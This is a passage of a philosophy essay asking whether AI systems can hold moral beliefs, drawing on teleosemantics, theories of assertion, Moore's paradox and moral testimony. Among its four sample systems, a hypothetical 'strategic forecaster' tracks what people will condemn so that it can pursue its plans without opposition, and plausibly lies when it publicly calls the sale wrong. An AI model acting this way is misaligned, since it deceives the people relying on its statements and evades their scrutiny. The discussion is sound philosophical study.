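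Horgan and Timmons conclude that the meaning of moral words depends on their role in guiding action, and that these words don't refer to properties at all. Sayre-McCord, by contrast, accepts that a property has to regulate our use of moral words, but thinks that the best moral theory, not the best science, determines which cases belong to the same kind. Utilitarians and egalitarians respond to different natural features when they call institutions just, but they can still be disagreeing about justice if both are responding, with more or less success, to institutions that really are just.

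Sayre-McCord also imagines a community that uses "justice" to guide its conduct but applies the word only to whatever conforms to its existing rules, which are nowhere near just. He thinks these people are talking about what their society approves of, not about justice. A system whose use of "wrong" responded only to public disapproval would be in the same position.

We could test whether a system is in that position by seeing what makes it change its verdicts. Sayre-McCord considers people who call everything that glitters "gold". If they would drop that criterion after learning more about the metal, they may well mean gold. Otherwise, they probably just mean "glittering". Similarly, we could show a system that a popular verdict rests on a morally irrelevant distinction, such as the color of the hospital's logo. If it changed its use of "wrong" only after the public noticed the problem,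 that would be evidence that it uses the word to mean public disapproval.

Deferring to human usage is an easier way for a model's *words* to be about wrongness. Grindrod argues that we should judge a model's output by theories of language instead of theories of mind, and that its words can have meaning because the model draws on an existing language. Someone who relies on chemists to say what counts as gold still means gold by "gold", not "what chemists call gold". A model could mean wrong by "wrong" for a similar reason. But even if the model defers to people about what "wrong" means, it could still choose its answer by predicting how raters will respond.

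### Would human moral beliefs pass?

People might fail this test too. On a common evolutionary account, moral attitudes spread because they helped our ancestors cooperate and keep their allies. Condemning theft could have had those benefits whether or not theft is wrong. An ancestor who tracked wrongness perfectly and defied the group in 20 cases out of 1,000 may well have left fewer descendants than a neighbor who always went along with the group.

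The same problem arises with children. Parents usually praise a child for calling an act wrong when they also think it is wrong, so a child who tracks her parents' verdicts will earn at least as much praise as one who tracks wrongness.

A naturalist can reply that if acts are wrong largely because they damage the ways people meet one another's needs, then evolutionary selection for cooperation was partly selection for noticing wrongness. But this reply depends on a contested theory of what wrongness is. The theory would also strengthen the case that training gave AI systems' states the function of tracking wrongness, because the verdicts they learn from would then carry a good deal of information about it.

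Another reply is that moral learning continues after childhood. People argue with one another, notice that they have treated similar cases differently, and hear from people harmed by a popular practice. Sometimes they give up verdicts that everyone around them shares. If they keep their later judgments because those judgments withstand this kind of criticism, learning may have given the judgments a function that evolution and parental praise didn't. Developers could train an assistant similarly by rewarding it for finding good objections to its own verdicts and its raters' verdicts. Somebody would still have to decide which objections were good, as in human argument.

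If neither reply works, strict teleosemantics implies that nobody has ever believed that slavery is wrong. It is much easier to accept that a state can be about wrongness without having the function of tracking it. In that case, failing this test would be no more evidence against moral beliefs in an AI system than it is in us. Expressivists can avoid the problem because they don't think moral judgment ever had the function of tracking a property. They could ask whether training gave a state the function of guiding conduct in the way that disapproval does.

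### The histories of the four sample systems

The verdict classifier has the simplest training history. If its raters' mistakes had a pattern, its output has the function of matching their verdicts rather than tracking wrongness. The classifier could contain another state that tracks wrongness as a step towards predicting those verdicts, but we would need evidence that such a state made them easier to predict.

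The text predictor's states have the function of helping it predict words. Some probably also have the function of tracking what particular writers think, since this helps it predict editorials and the finance director's speech. A state that tracked wrongness itself would have helped much less.

The assistant has the most mixed training history. Pre-training favoured states that track opinions, and post-training may have added a general function of saying what is true. Whether that function extends to moral claims depends on details such as how often training rewarded the assistant for departing from a popular verdict with good reason, which developers could in principle record. If training never rewarded this, we have no grounds in that history for saying that the assistant's states track wrongness rather than its raters' opinions.

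The functions of the strategic forecaster's states depend on how it became strategic. If training rewarded it for carrying out its plans without provoking opposition, its forecasts have the function of tracking what people will condemn. Its additional state, which responds to consent and compensation, may have survived only because it once helped predict lawsuits, in which case it is about what patients will demand. But the forecaster could also have begun as an assistant whose training gave that state the function of tracking wrongs, and become strategic later. The state would then still be about wrongs, at least until further training gave it another function, just as a frog that has spent years in a tank without flies still has a state for detecting them.

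## Can an AI system's statement that an act is wrong be an assertion of what it believes?

We normally find out whether a colleague thinks the hospital's sale was wrong by asking her, without looking into how she came by her moral views. If she says "It was wrong" and means it, she thinks it was wrong. The assertion-based test applies this standard to AI systems. Under this test, a system believes an act is wrong if it sincerely asserts that the act is wrong.

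The system's output may not be an assertion, and even if it is, it may not be good evidence of belief. A parrot that squawks "It was wrong" asserts nothing, while a press officer who says it because her employer told her to makes an assertion she may not believe.

### The risk of circularity

A sincere assertion is usually defined as one the speaker believes. By that definition the test is correct but useless, because we would have to know whether the system believes the sale was wrong before we could call its statement sincere.

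If we drop the word "sincerely", liars pass the test, so some philosophers connect assertion to belief more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* attributes to Max Black and Donald Davidson the idea that someone who asserts a claim represents herself as believing it. The press officer does that whether or not she believes what she says. An actor who says on stage that he is in the biology department doesn't represent himself as believing it in the relevant sense, because nobody invites the audience to think that he himself does.

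A second circularity arises if we define assertion in terms of belief. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that asserting involves deciding whether to say what one believes. If he was right, we have to show that a system can have beliefs before we can count any of its outputs as assertions. An account of assertion that doesn't mention belief is therefore more useful here.

### A function and something to lose

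Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function if its purpose is to describe how things are. Models that have only been pre-trained don't meet this requirement, because they were trained to produce probable outputs, whether or not those outputs were true. Models fine-tuned for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to what reliable sources support), may meet it.

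But a model could meet the requirement on some subjects and fail it on others. If training gave its moral statements only the function of matching its raters' judgments (see the previous section), those statements may describe only what people think.

The sanction requirement comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. As Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots*, Butlin and Viebahn think a speaker meets this requirement only if listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to their assessments, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users learn which chatbots to trust, and training on human feedback arguably makes some models sensitive to people's assessments. But Butlin and Viebahn think even advanced chatbots fail the third condition, because they have no interests that a loss of credibility could harm.

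They defend this condition with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their reports, but it doesn't seem to assert that the room is cold, and pressing the button doesn't seem to sanction it.

They suggest that the result would probably change if a system were conscious or cared about some properties of itself or its environment. This makes the verdict less certain for AI agents than for simple chatbots. Suppose an agent is running a long project, and users stop giving it access to their files after it misleads them. An interpretationist who already explains the agent's behaviour by saying it wants to finish the project could say that losing credibility is bad for it. Someone who thinks caring requires feelings would disagree.

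It is also odd to require that a speaker have something to lose before she can assert anything. A nurse who retires tomorrow and no longer cares what people think of her can still tell the board that the sale was wrong. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that she is the kind of speaker who can be harmed by a loss of trust, even if it wouldn't harm her now. That seems fair, but it shows that the requirement concerns a speaker's general standing among other people and has little to do with whether she believes a particular statement.

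### Whose statement is it?

Sometimes a person or organisation is responsible for what a machine says. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares machine speech to that of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to the shop for flour. He is responsible for what she says. Butlin and Viebahn agree that people can use AI systems to make such proxy assertions. If the hospital's new management has the assistant publish an apology for the sale, the apology is the management's.

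An AI system's output can't be treated as a person's or company's assertion if nobody has adopted it as their own. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* describes a case in which Reuters asked the AI company xAI for comment and received a stock three-word reply. Its journalists also saw a post by Grok, the company's chatbot, expressing deep regret for having generated and shared an image. Reuters initially treated the post as a statement, and other outlets then reported what xAI "says". But xAI had not said this, so if Grok can't make assertions either, nobody had expressed any regret.

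Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that to assert something, a speaker must also be capable of what he calls discursive respect. When people successfully tell each other things, the speaker is disposed to take proper account of what the listener wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, respect calls for reciprocity, and someone who benefits from it without returning it is "mooching". So if language models had discursive respect for us, we would owe them respect in return. Almotahari thinks we don't, and concludes that they lack discursive respect and can't assert.

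Defenders of machine assertion argue that airport passengers learn of a gate change in the same way whether an employee or a computer announces it over the loudspeaker, so the computer's announcement should count as an assertion if the employee's does. Almotahari answers that if the computer's announcement relies on cooperation, the argument about respect applies to it too. If it doesn't rely on cooperation, it passes on knowledge in a fundamentally different way from human assertion, perhaps as a reliable clock does.

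The weaker step in the argument is the inference from what we owe the models to what they are like. An assistant that works out what a user needs to know and adjusts its answer seems to have much of the disposition that Almotahari describes. If we still owe it nothing, the disposition alone may not be enough to create an obligation. Anyone unsure whether we owe AI systems respect should be equally unsure of the conclusion.

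### Do the words mean anything?

A more radical objection is that a language model's outputs have no literal meaning, in which case they can't be assertions about anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) starts with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she has seen the animal, when everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she has said something false. So her intention helps to determine what she said, even though her listeners would interpret her words differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the same is true of all words, since any sound or mark could have had many meanings and a speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply, and they think language models lack such intentions.

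"Wrong" can mean "immoral" or, in Hare's inverted-commas sense, "what people call immoral". If an AI system has no intentions, there may be no fact about which it meant.

One reply, described in the previous section, is that a model can defer to the people whose language it uses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that deference covers only unusual cases, such as when Sita repeats a sentence she overheard about a bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant.

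It seems better to challenge Williams and Bayne's claim that models have no intentions. They cite work by Todd and colleagues on "function vectors", internal states that represent a task such as translating English into Spanish. Researchers can start or interrupt the task by changing these states, so the states do part of what an intention does. Researchers could look for a similar state behind the assistant's use of "wrong" and test whether changing it affects whether the assistant goes on to discuss consent or opinion polls. If they found one, it would play the same role for "wrong" as Sita's intention does for "bat".

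Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless but thinks they are meaningful within a game of make-believe. Users treat the chatbot as a character who can speak, and they can do so without being deluded. They can also learn from the game, as someone can learn where the town of Crotone is by imagining Italy as a boot. On this view, the assistant condemns the sale only within the make-believe, just as Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street only within the stories.

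Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, apart from how well each works as a prop. Mallory's view seems to leave something out, because a chatbot can defend what it said about the sale, explain it and withdraw it when it learns more, and a calculator can't do any of this with its answers.

Mallory's theory is about speech, however, and doesn't settle what a system represents internally. A parrot's brain can represent things even if its "words" mean nothing. Similarly, the assistant could believe that the sale was wrong even if all its outputs were meaningless, if it met the requirements for belief in some other way.

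### Partial assertion

Williams and Bayne think the evidence on both sides supports an intermediate view. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, but she may only partly understand what she is saying, her listener's mind and the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter, and they put current chatbots in the same category, though with different strengths. Chatbots are better than toddlers at defending and explaining what they say, which the recalibrating thermometer cannot do at all.

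Mitchell Green and Jan Michel have objected that speech acts don't come in degrees. This is convincing for betting, since a person has either placed a bet or not, but less convincing for assertion, because children acquire the abilities it requires gradually. But the intermediate view weakens the test, because if the assistant only partly asserts that the sale was wrong, its statement can't show by itself that it fully believes this. Williams and Bayne suggest that chatbots may also turn out to be only "proto-believers".

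The philosopher Neri Marsili takes a pluralist view, on which machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, according to *Neri Marsili on "Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI"*, a talk announcement from the NOVA Institute of Philosophy. This explains why people have conflicting intuitions about whether chatbots assert. It is less helpful for finding out what a chatbot believes, because the conceptions differ in how closely they tie assertion to belief. If asserting something just means proposing that everybody accept it for the purposes of the conversation, a chatbot may well assert that an act is wrong, but this tells us nothing about its beliefs. If asserting something means expressing a belief, we have to establish that the chatbot has the belief before we can count its statement as an assertion.

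### What models know about asserting

We might expect a system that makes assertions to understand what an assertion commits a speaker to. Philosophers illustrate this commitment with Moore's paradox: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" could easily be true, but it is absurd to assert. In six experiments with 600 participants, *Moore perspective-taking* (Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández, 2026) found that people judge such sentences more acceptable than contradictions.

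*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 200 sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The models generally ranked them between ordinary sentences and contradictions. In a second version, the speaker, Robin, reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it. With this change, the share of cases in which models said her words made sense rose by 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. For ordinary sentences, the same change raised the share by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. So most of the models distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud.

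They may do this by recalling a rule. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. The models' judgments about speakers were also inconsistent. In one example, someone has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. Most of the models predicted that she wouldn't say "It's safe, but I don't believe that". But when given that sentence and asked who might have said it, many of the same models judged her a likely speaker. This inconsistency appeared across model families and sizes.

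The experiment is also about Robin's statements, not the models' own. A system can apply the rule that asserting something commits a speaker to believing it, even if the system's own assertions don't commit it to anything.

### "It is wrong but I do not disapprove of it"

Moral statements may commit a speaker to more than a belief. Expressivists hold that "The sale was wrong" expresses disapproval the way "The gate is closed" expresses a belief about the gate. If so, a speaker who calls the sale wrong is sincere only if she disapproves of it. An AI system that calls the sale wrong could know every fact about it and predict everybody's verdict, but still be insincere because it doesn't disapprove of the sale.

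Woods (2014), in *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox*, uses the paradox to argue against expressivism. Woods thinks "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" doesn't sound as absurd as "It's raining but I don't believe it is", though it should if moral statements express disapproval just as other statements express belief.

Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, asked people whether sentences like "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" make sense. In the first of their main studies, they analysed answers from 48 people about murder, volunteering, eating meat and an unspecified act. People accepted the sentence about murder less often than "Murder is wrong but Bill doesn't disapprove of it". The difference was larger when the sentences ended with "don't think that it is wrong" or "doesn't think that it is wrong", so denying one's own disapproval sounded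 odd, but less odd than denying one's own belief. Converted into a probability, their regression estimate gives a typical participant about a 54% chance of accepting the sentence about not disapproving, which is not statistically different from 50%.

Some participants may have taken "wrong" in the inverted-commas sense. In a study of 54 other people, the researchers added "that's my opinion" after the moral claim to discourage this reading. The estimated chance of acceptance fell to about 15%, and the gap between "I" and "Bill" grew. In a study of 53 people, adding "under any circumstance" instead did not detectably change the gap.

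The first study may exaggerate the difference between disapproval and belief. It excluded 32 of its 80 recruits for accepting too many of Moore's sentences or rejecting too many of the versions about other people. The remaining participants were therefore bound to react strongly to "I don't think that it is wrong", but no similar rule screened them for their reactions to sentences about disapproval.

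Still, the effect of "that's my opinion" suggests that people sometimes hear even another person's "That is wrong" as a report of what others think. When an assistant says it, people have more reason to ask whether it is stating its own belief or reporting what others think. Adding "in my view" won't answer that question if training taught the assistant to add those words.

### Verdicts, reports and roles

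When the assistant says "The sale was wrong", it could be giving its own verdict, reporting other people's verdicts, or playing a role. Williams and Bayne note that we expect people who assert something to defend it against reasonable challenges and to retract it if it proves unsupported. What counts as a defence or a reason to retract depends on which of these the speaker was doing.

| Follow-up | Own verdict | Report of others' verdicts | Line in a role |
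|---|---|---|---|
| "Most people now approve of the sale." | Keeps it, unless their reasons are good | Withdraws it | Does what the character would do |
| "The patients had consented, but nobody knows." | Withdraws it | Keeps it | Does what the character would do |
| "Why was it wrong?" | Cites features of the sale, such as secrecy | Cites polls or commentators | Gives the character's reasons |
| "Is that what you think, outside the role?" | Repeats it | Says it was describing opinion | May say the opposite |

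The last question is of limited use because post-training teaches a model to speak as an assistant. A model that steps out of the finance director's role may only be returning to the assistant role.

These answers show what the system is presenting as true but not whether it believes it, because a system that is only good at predicting what people will say could give the same answers as a principled speaker.

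An assertion is evidence of belief to the extent that the speaker is more likely to make it if she believes it than if she doesn't. Suppose 90% of clerks who think a sale was wrong would say so in private, and 10% of those who don't think so would say it too. Hearing a clerk say it multiplies the odds that she believes it by nine. If training has made an assistant condemn such sales 99% of the time when it believes they are wrong and 97% of the time when it doesn't, its statement multiplies the odds by only about 1.02. An unpopular verdict on an unfamiliar case would be better evidence, because training gave the assistant no particular reason to produce it.

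### How the four sample systems do

On Butlin and Viebahn's account, the text predictor makes no assertions because its outputs have no descriptive function. The verdict classifier's labels may have a descriptive function, but they most plausibly describe what its raters would say. The classifier, like the thermometer, also loses nothing when it is wrong.

The assistant is a borderline case of an asserter. It does much of what asserters do, since it can defend its verdict by pointing to the missing consent and withdraw the verdict if the patients turn out to have agreed. But whether anyone can sanction it depends on whether it cares about anything.

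There may be a stronger case that the strategic forecaster makes assertions than that the assistant does. Its plans depend on people's trust, so losing credibility is bad for it, at least if having such plans counts as caring about something. It is also plausibly lying when it publicly calls the sale wrong, and only a speaker who can assert can lie. We should therefore trust its moral statements least, even though it most clearly meets the sanction requirement.

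The test can also miss a belief. Suppose an engineer removes the assistant's ability to produce text but leaves it in charge of the hospital's records. It still blocks transfers that patients haven't agreed to and allows the rest, but it can no longer assert anything. If it believed that secret sales were wrong before the change, and the states that guided its reasoning and choices are still there, it still has a moral belief, just as the Muscovite who kept quiet about the purges did.

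## Could perfect prediction of human verdicts ever amount to holding them?

Perfect prediction would not be enough, because a system could know what everyone will say about an act and have no view of the act itself. But predicting people that well might require much of what goes into a moral belief, and the system might need only one further step to hold one. That step would depend on what moral words mean, whether we can hold moral beliefs on trust, and how the predictor works.

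A perfect predictor would never be mistaken about anyone's verdict on any act. Given a description of the hospital's sale, it could list exactly who would condemn the sale. It would do equally well with unfamiliar acts and unusual wordings, so it would have none of the weaknesses that researchers found in the models of 2025.

### The anthropologist who disagrees

An anthropologist spends ten years in a village where people care a great deal about chastity. She learns to predict which clothes, jokes and friendships the villagers will call lewd, and eventually she is always right. She sees nothing wrong with any of these things herself. Her predictions help her avoid giving offence and write her book, but improving them doesn't bring her closer to sharing the villagers' verdicts.

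A person can say "Everyone here will call that dance wrong, but it isn't" without contradicting herself, even if "everyone" covers the whole human race. The sentence sounds odd if "everyone" includes the speaker as she is now, since she would be denying something she believes, as in Moore's paradox, but not if it includes only the speaker as she will be later. A clerk who is about to join a data broker may expect that in ten years she will call secret data sales harmless, and think now that she will be mistaken. So even a perfect forecast of one's own later verdicts isn't itself a verdict. An AI system could be in the clerk's position if it predicted what it would say after its next round of training.

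The anthropologist is an easy case because she has verdicts of her own that conflict with her forecasts. The perfect predictor might have no verdicts of its own, but that wouldn't mean it agreed with the ones it predicted. A librarian, for example, could compile a table of what every religion forbids without ever asking herself whether any of it is wrong.

### Looking at the act

The way people work out what they believe gives another reason to distinguish forecasts from verdicts. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that someone asked whether she *thinks* there will be a third world war considers the same world events as someone asked whether there *will* be one. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, explains that philosophers call beliefs "transparent" because we look through them at whatever they are about. Richard Moran holds that a rational person can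 report her belief about a subject by considering only the subject. In his view, she is then committing herself to the truth of what she believes as well as describing her own mind.

A nurse who asks herself whether she believes the sale was wrong will think about the patients, the secrecy and the clinic. To forecast other people's verdicts, she would also have to think about what they know, whom they trust and whether the clinic treated their relatives. If she learns that the hospital's chairman owns the local newspaper, she should expect fewer people to condemn the sale, but the chairman's ownership of the paper has no bearing on whether the sale was wrong.

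The perfect predictor also has to consider the act, since people's verdicts depend on it, but it must then work out what those verdicts will be. If it answers "Was the sale wrong?" by working out what people will say, it is answering a different question. It might even predict its own answers from records of what it has said before. Moran thinks a person who could learn about her own beliefs only from that kind of evidence would be estranged from herself and less than fully rational.

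Transparency is an imperfect test of belief, though, because people sometimes learn what they believe from evidence about themselves, such as the memory of what they told a friend that morning. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) also describes the puzzle of why someone should be able to learn what is in her own mind from facts about political turmoil in Eastern Europe. Evans did little to solve it.

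Gertler's main objection is that looking outward to find out what you believe can create a belief instead of revealing one. Someone who is asked whether she believes it is raining may look out of the window and only then form the belief. Gertler compares this to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. To learn what you believed before the question, you would have to rely only on evidence you already had. Most adults have never considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but they can say at once that there are none, based on what they already know.

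This objection matters to anyone who questions an AI system about its moral beliefs. Suppose an assistant approves a sale of patients' data, and a researcher then asks whether the sale was wrong. The assistant thinks about consent for the first time and says the sale was wrong. That could be a real verdict, reached by considering the act, but it didn't exist when the assistant approved the sale, so it can't help explain the approval.

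### Must a successful predictor share the concern?

John McDowell's work on moral language suggests that the anthropologist could not exist, because nobody could predict the villagers perfectly without caring about what they care about. McDowell imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who doesn't share its outlook. Even if every moral difference between two acts depends on some non-moral difference between them, there may be no way to say what all the acts the community calls lewd have in common, except that they are lewd.

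Philosophers use "shapelessness" for the claim that the acts a moral term covers share no non-moral pattern. Margaret Little gives the example of cruelty. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite somebody to a party can all be cruel, while causing the pain of a spinal tap is not. It is hard to say what the cruel acts have in common without using the idea of cruelty. Simon Kirchin adds that small details can keep reversing the verdict. Not sharing chocolate with a child who longs for it may be unkind, kind if her teeth are at risk, and unkind again if someone has just hurt her feelings.

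McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains. Some of them split a concept like lewdness into a neutral description and an attitude towards whatever fits it. If that were possible, an outsider could learn the description, ignore the attitude and still apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thinks she couldn't, so he rejects the split.

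A perfect predictor applies "wrong" to new acts exactly as people do. If doing that requires sharing people's moral concerns, the predictor must share them. It would then be strange to say that the predictor has no moral beliefs, since it shares people's concerns and agrees with all their verdicts.

It is not clear that moral concepts are shapeless. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, notes that McDowell claimed only to remove a "prejudice" against the idea, not to establish it. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, by Frank Jackson and colleagues, starts from the fact that our moral judgments depend heavily on descriptive information. We may think that breaking a promise was wrong, change our minds on learning that it saved a life, and change them back on learning that it cost many more. The paper then argues that shapelessness conflicts with a platitude about how predicates work. Tsu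 (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, offers a limited defense of shapelessness.

Väyrynen thinks many nonmoral words are shapeless in the way moral concepts are said to be. We probably can't say what all painful experiences have in common without using the idea of pain, and biologists may be unable to define some bodily structures without using the vocabulary of anatomy. So a system might need the concept of pain to predict what people will call painful, but it wouldn't have to be in pain. Likewise, even if moral concepts are shapeless, a perfect predictor of moral verdicts might need the concept of wrongness without judging anything to be wrong.

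Understanding a concern also differs from sharing it. Bernard Williams, who accepted McDowell's argument, said that an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of a word like "chaste". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, this means she has to imagine accepting that point while she works out how the people she studies will use the word. She can stop imagining it when she finishes her work. A good con artist also knows what his victims find generous or shameful, and he uses this knowledge to rob them.

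A language model has a further advantage over McDowell's outsider, who sees which acts the insiders condemn but can compare them only in neutral terms. The model has read the insiders' arguments, apologies and gossip, which use their moral vocabulary, and it can learn the pattern of their verdicts from these. Similarly, someone who has lost her sense of smell could learn to predict wine critics' scores by reading a million of their reviews. Her success would show that the critics can taste the difference between wines, but it wouldn't show that she can.

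To borrow verdicts in this way, the perfect predictor needs more than memory, because it is also right about acts that nobody has written about. It must have learned how people weigh consent against a benefit to the poor. That is a kind of moral competence, and it is more than the verdict classifier needs for familiar cases. But the predictor could still use this competence only to work out what other people would say, as the con artist does, without holding the verdicts itself.

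Sharing a concern doesn't guarantee accurate prediction either. The philosopher Karen Jones describes Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognizing it. He often can't see why the women he knows call a man sexist, even when they explain. Peter has moral beliefs about sexism, but a con artist could predict the women's verdicts far better than he can.

McDowell's argument gives us a reason to think the perfect predictor understands people's moral concerns. To have verdicts of its own, it would also have to treat those concerns as reasons when it judges an act, instead of only as facts about the people whose verdicts it predicts.

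### If wrongness depends on what people would say

Some philosophers think that whether an act is wrong depends on how people would respond to it under ideal conditions. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is wrong if an ideal observer, who is impartial and knows all the non-moral facts, would disapprove of it. Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), held that the things of value are exactly those we would tend to value under ideal conditions. By valuing something he meant desiring to desire it, so a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes doesn't value them. Lewis's theory is about value in general, but Smith (1989) defended a related theory of rightness.

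When Lewis's formula is applied to wrongness, an act is wrong if and only if we would disapprove of it under ideal conditions. If this is correct, correctly predicting what we would disapprove of under those conditions seems to amount to knowing what is wrong.

But the perfect predictor forecasts actual verdicts, and nobody has ever judged anything under ideal conditions. It might try to infer the ideal verdict from how people's opinions change as they learn more. Suppose that 30% of people who know only that the hospital raised money for a clinic say it did wrong. That rises to 60% among those who also know that it sold the patients' data, and to 85% among those who also know that it never asked the patients. The predictor could estimate that 95% of people who knew everything would condemn the hospital.

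Ideal judges might need to be calm as well as informed, or to vividly imagine what the clinic means to people who can't afford a doctor. If 95% of calm judges would condemn the sale but only 65% of the more imaginative ones would, the predictor needs to know which group is closer to ideal, and it can't learn that just by predicting actual people's verdicts perfectly. If "ideal" means "good at recognizing what is wrong", the predictor already needs some moral beliefs to choose between the groups. Even if the definition is purely non-moral, whether ideal judges would be right remains an open question.

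It also matters who "we" are, because people might not all respond alike, even under ideal conditions. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan, 2012) discusses this problem. One solution is to make value relative, so that what is wrong for a person or group depends on how they would respond. A perfect predictor could then learn what is wrong for us from its forecasts about us, but what is wrong for the predictor would depend on its own responses under ideal conditions, if it has any.

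Pigden explains in *Desiring to Desire* that Lewis wanted his definition of "good" to show why judging something good tends to motivate us. We often come to want what we want to want, so believing that something is good can give us a reason to pursue it. A system that isn't one of "us" could know everything we want to want and still not be motivated to pursue it.

G. E. Moore had already rejected the idea that "good" means "what we desire to desire" in 1903. Pigden suspects that he was responding to Bertrand Russell, who had proposed it in 1897. Moore's open question argument starts from the fact that we can sensibly ask "Is what we desire to desire good?", whereas anyone who understands the question "Are bachelors unmarried?" already knows the answer. He concluded that "good" and "what we desire to desire" differ in meaning and therefore stand for different properties.

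Each of Moore's steps has a well-known problem. Expressions with different meanings can stand for the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. Two expressions can also have the same meaning without this being obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* points out that if it were always obvious, any successful definition of a concept would seem uninformative.

However, distinguishing verdicts from forecasts requires much less than Moore tried to prove. Someone in 1700 could believe that there was water in a glass without believing anything about H₂O, although they are the same thing. Similarly, the predictor could believe that ideal people would disapprove of the sale without believing that it was wrong, even if those turn out to be the same fact. It would represent the correct property, but not *as* wrongness. As long as the question "They would disapprove, but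 was it wrong?" makes sense to the predictor, it can accept the first part and have no answer to the second.

Lewis could reply that his theory is a definition, so a predictor with the concept of value would accept the connection if it thought for long enough. That may be true, but the predictor wouldn't have the belief until it had done that thinking. Similarly, a student can know that every point on a curve is the same distance from its center without yet realizing that the curve is a circle.

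Pigden also thinks the definition is probably mistaken, and defends a weaker version of Moore's argument. If some competent speakers find it obvious that two phrases differ in meaning, that is evidence, though not proof, that they do. Martin Luther would have found it absurd to treat the desires of sinful humans as a guide to what is good. Lewis wanted a specific example of something that ideal humans would wrongly value or fail to value, and Pigden takes one from science fiction, in which aliens see humanity as a greedy species that will ruin every planet it reaches. Even ideal humans wouldn't want humanity to die out, but we can conceive of the aliens being right that the universe would be better without us. An AI system could likewise doubt that the verdicts it predicts from us are right, and it would have less reason than we do to dismiss that doubt.

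On these theories, then, predicting a verdict would amount to holding it only if the system predicted people's responses under the right conditions and concluded from them that the act is wrong.

### Taking people's word for it

People often acquire moral beliefs from others. Suppose a new clerk at the hospital asks an experienced nurse whether it is wrong to send records to a drug company, and the nurse says that it is but is too busy to explain. The clerk believes her and refuses to send them. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls this pure moral testimony, a moral claim made without giving reasons. The clerk's belief is based entirely on the nurse's verdict, and an AI system could perhaps form a moral belief in the same way from a verdict it has predicted.

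Many philosophers find moral deference odd. It is fine to ask a friend whether animals can suffer, but it seems less fine to ask her whether eating them is wrong and simply adopt her answer. Sarah McGrath treats this oddness as a "datum" that any theory of morality has to explain. It is especially puzzling for moral realists, because if there are moral facts, we might expect to be able to learn them from experts as we learn other facts.

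The proposed explanations mostly don't deny that the clerk has a moral belief, and the four described here are all compatible with her having one. Hills thinks the clerk may even gain moral knowledge from the nurse, but not moral understanding. Robert Howell thinks that moral beliefs acquired this way may be cut off from a person's feelings, motives and other beliefs, which is bad for her character. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the oddness of moral deference by comparing it to deferring to someone no better placed to know than you are. Paulina Sliwa thinks there is nothing wrong with moral deference, and that some standard examples seem odd only because the person asking doesn't know something basic, such as that it is wrong to kill innocent people.

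Most philosophers also agree that some people *should* defer, including children and adults with poor judgment, like Peter. An AI system without reliable moral judgment would be in a similar position, and it could reasonably adopt the verdicts of people who judge better. If it predicts the nurse's verdicts perfectly, it can adopt them without asking her.

The system has to trust the nurse's judgment for her verdict to change its own view, and it can predict her verdict without trusting it. Suppose the system starts with a credence of 0.5 that sending the records is wrong, and is certain that the nurse will call it wrong. If it thinks that she condemns 80% of wrong acts of this kind and 20% of permissible ones, her verdict multiplies the odds by four, and its credence rises to 0.8. If it thinks that she condemns half of the wrong acts and half of the permissible ones, its credence should stay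 at 0.5.

The two percentages can't come from her verdicts alone, because they compare those verdicts with what is really wrong. The system needs either some moral beliefs of its own to check her verdicts against, or a starting assumption that people like her are reliable. Children seem to begin with such an assumption and revise it later. Developers could give a system the same assumption.

If a system assumed that people were always right, its credence that an act is wrong would always match its forecast of their verdict, so we might suspect that it uses "wrong" only as a label for what people condemn. A small child who believes everything her parents say about right and wrong may look the same. But if they tell her that it is fine to tease a disabled neighbor, her belief is false even if she correctly predicted what they would say, and she may later realize that she was wrong about teasing.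 To defer as she does, the system would have to count accepting a false verdict as its own mistake, even when it had predicted people's verdicts correctly.

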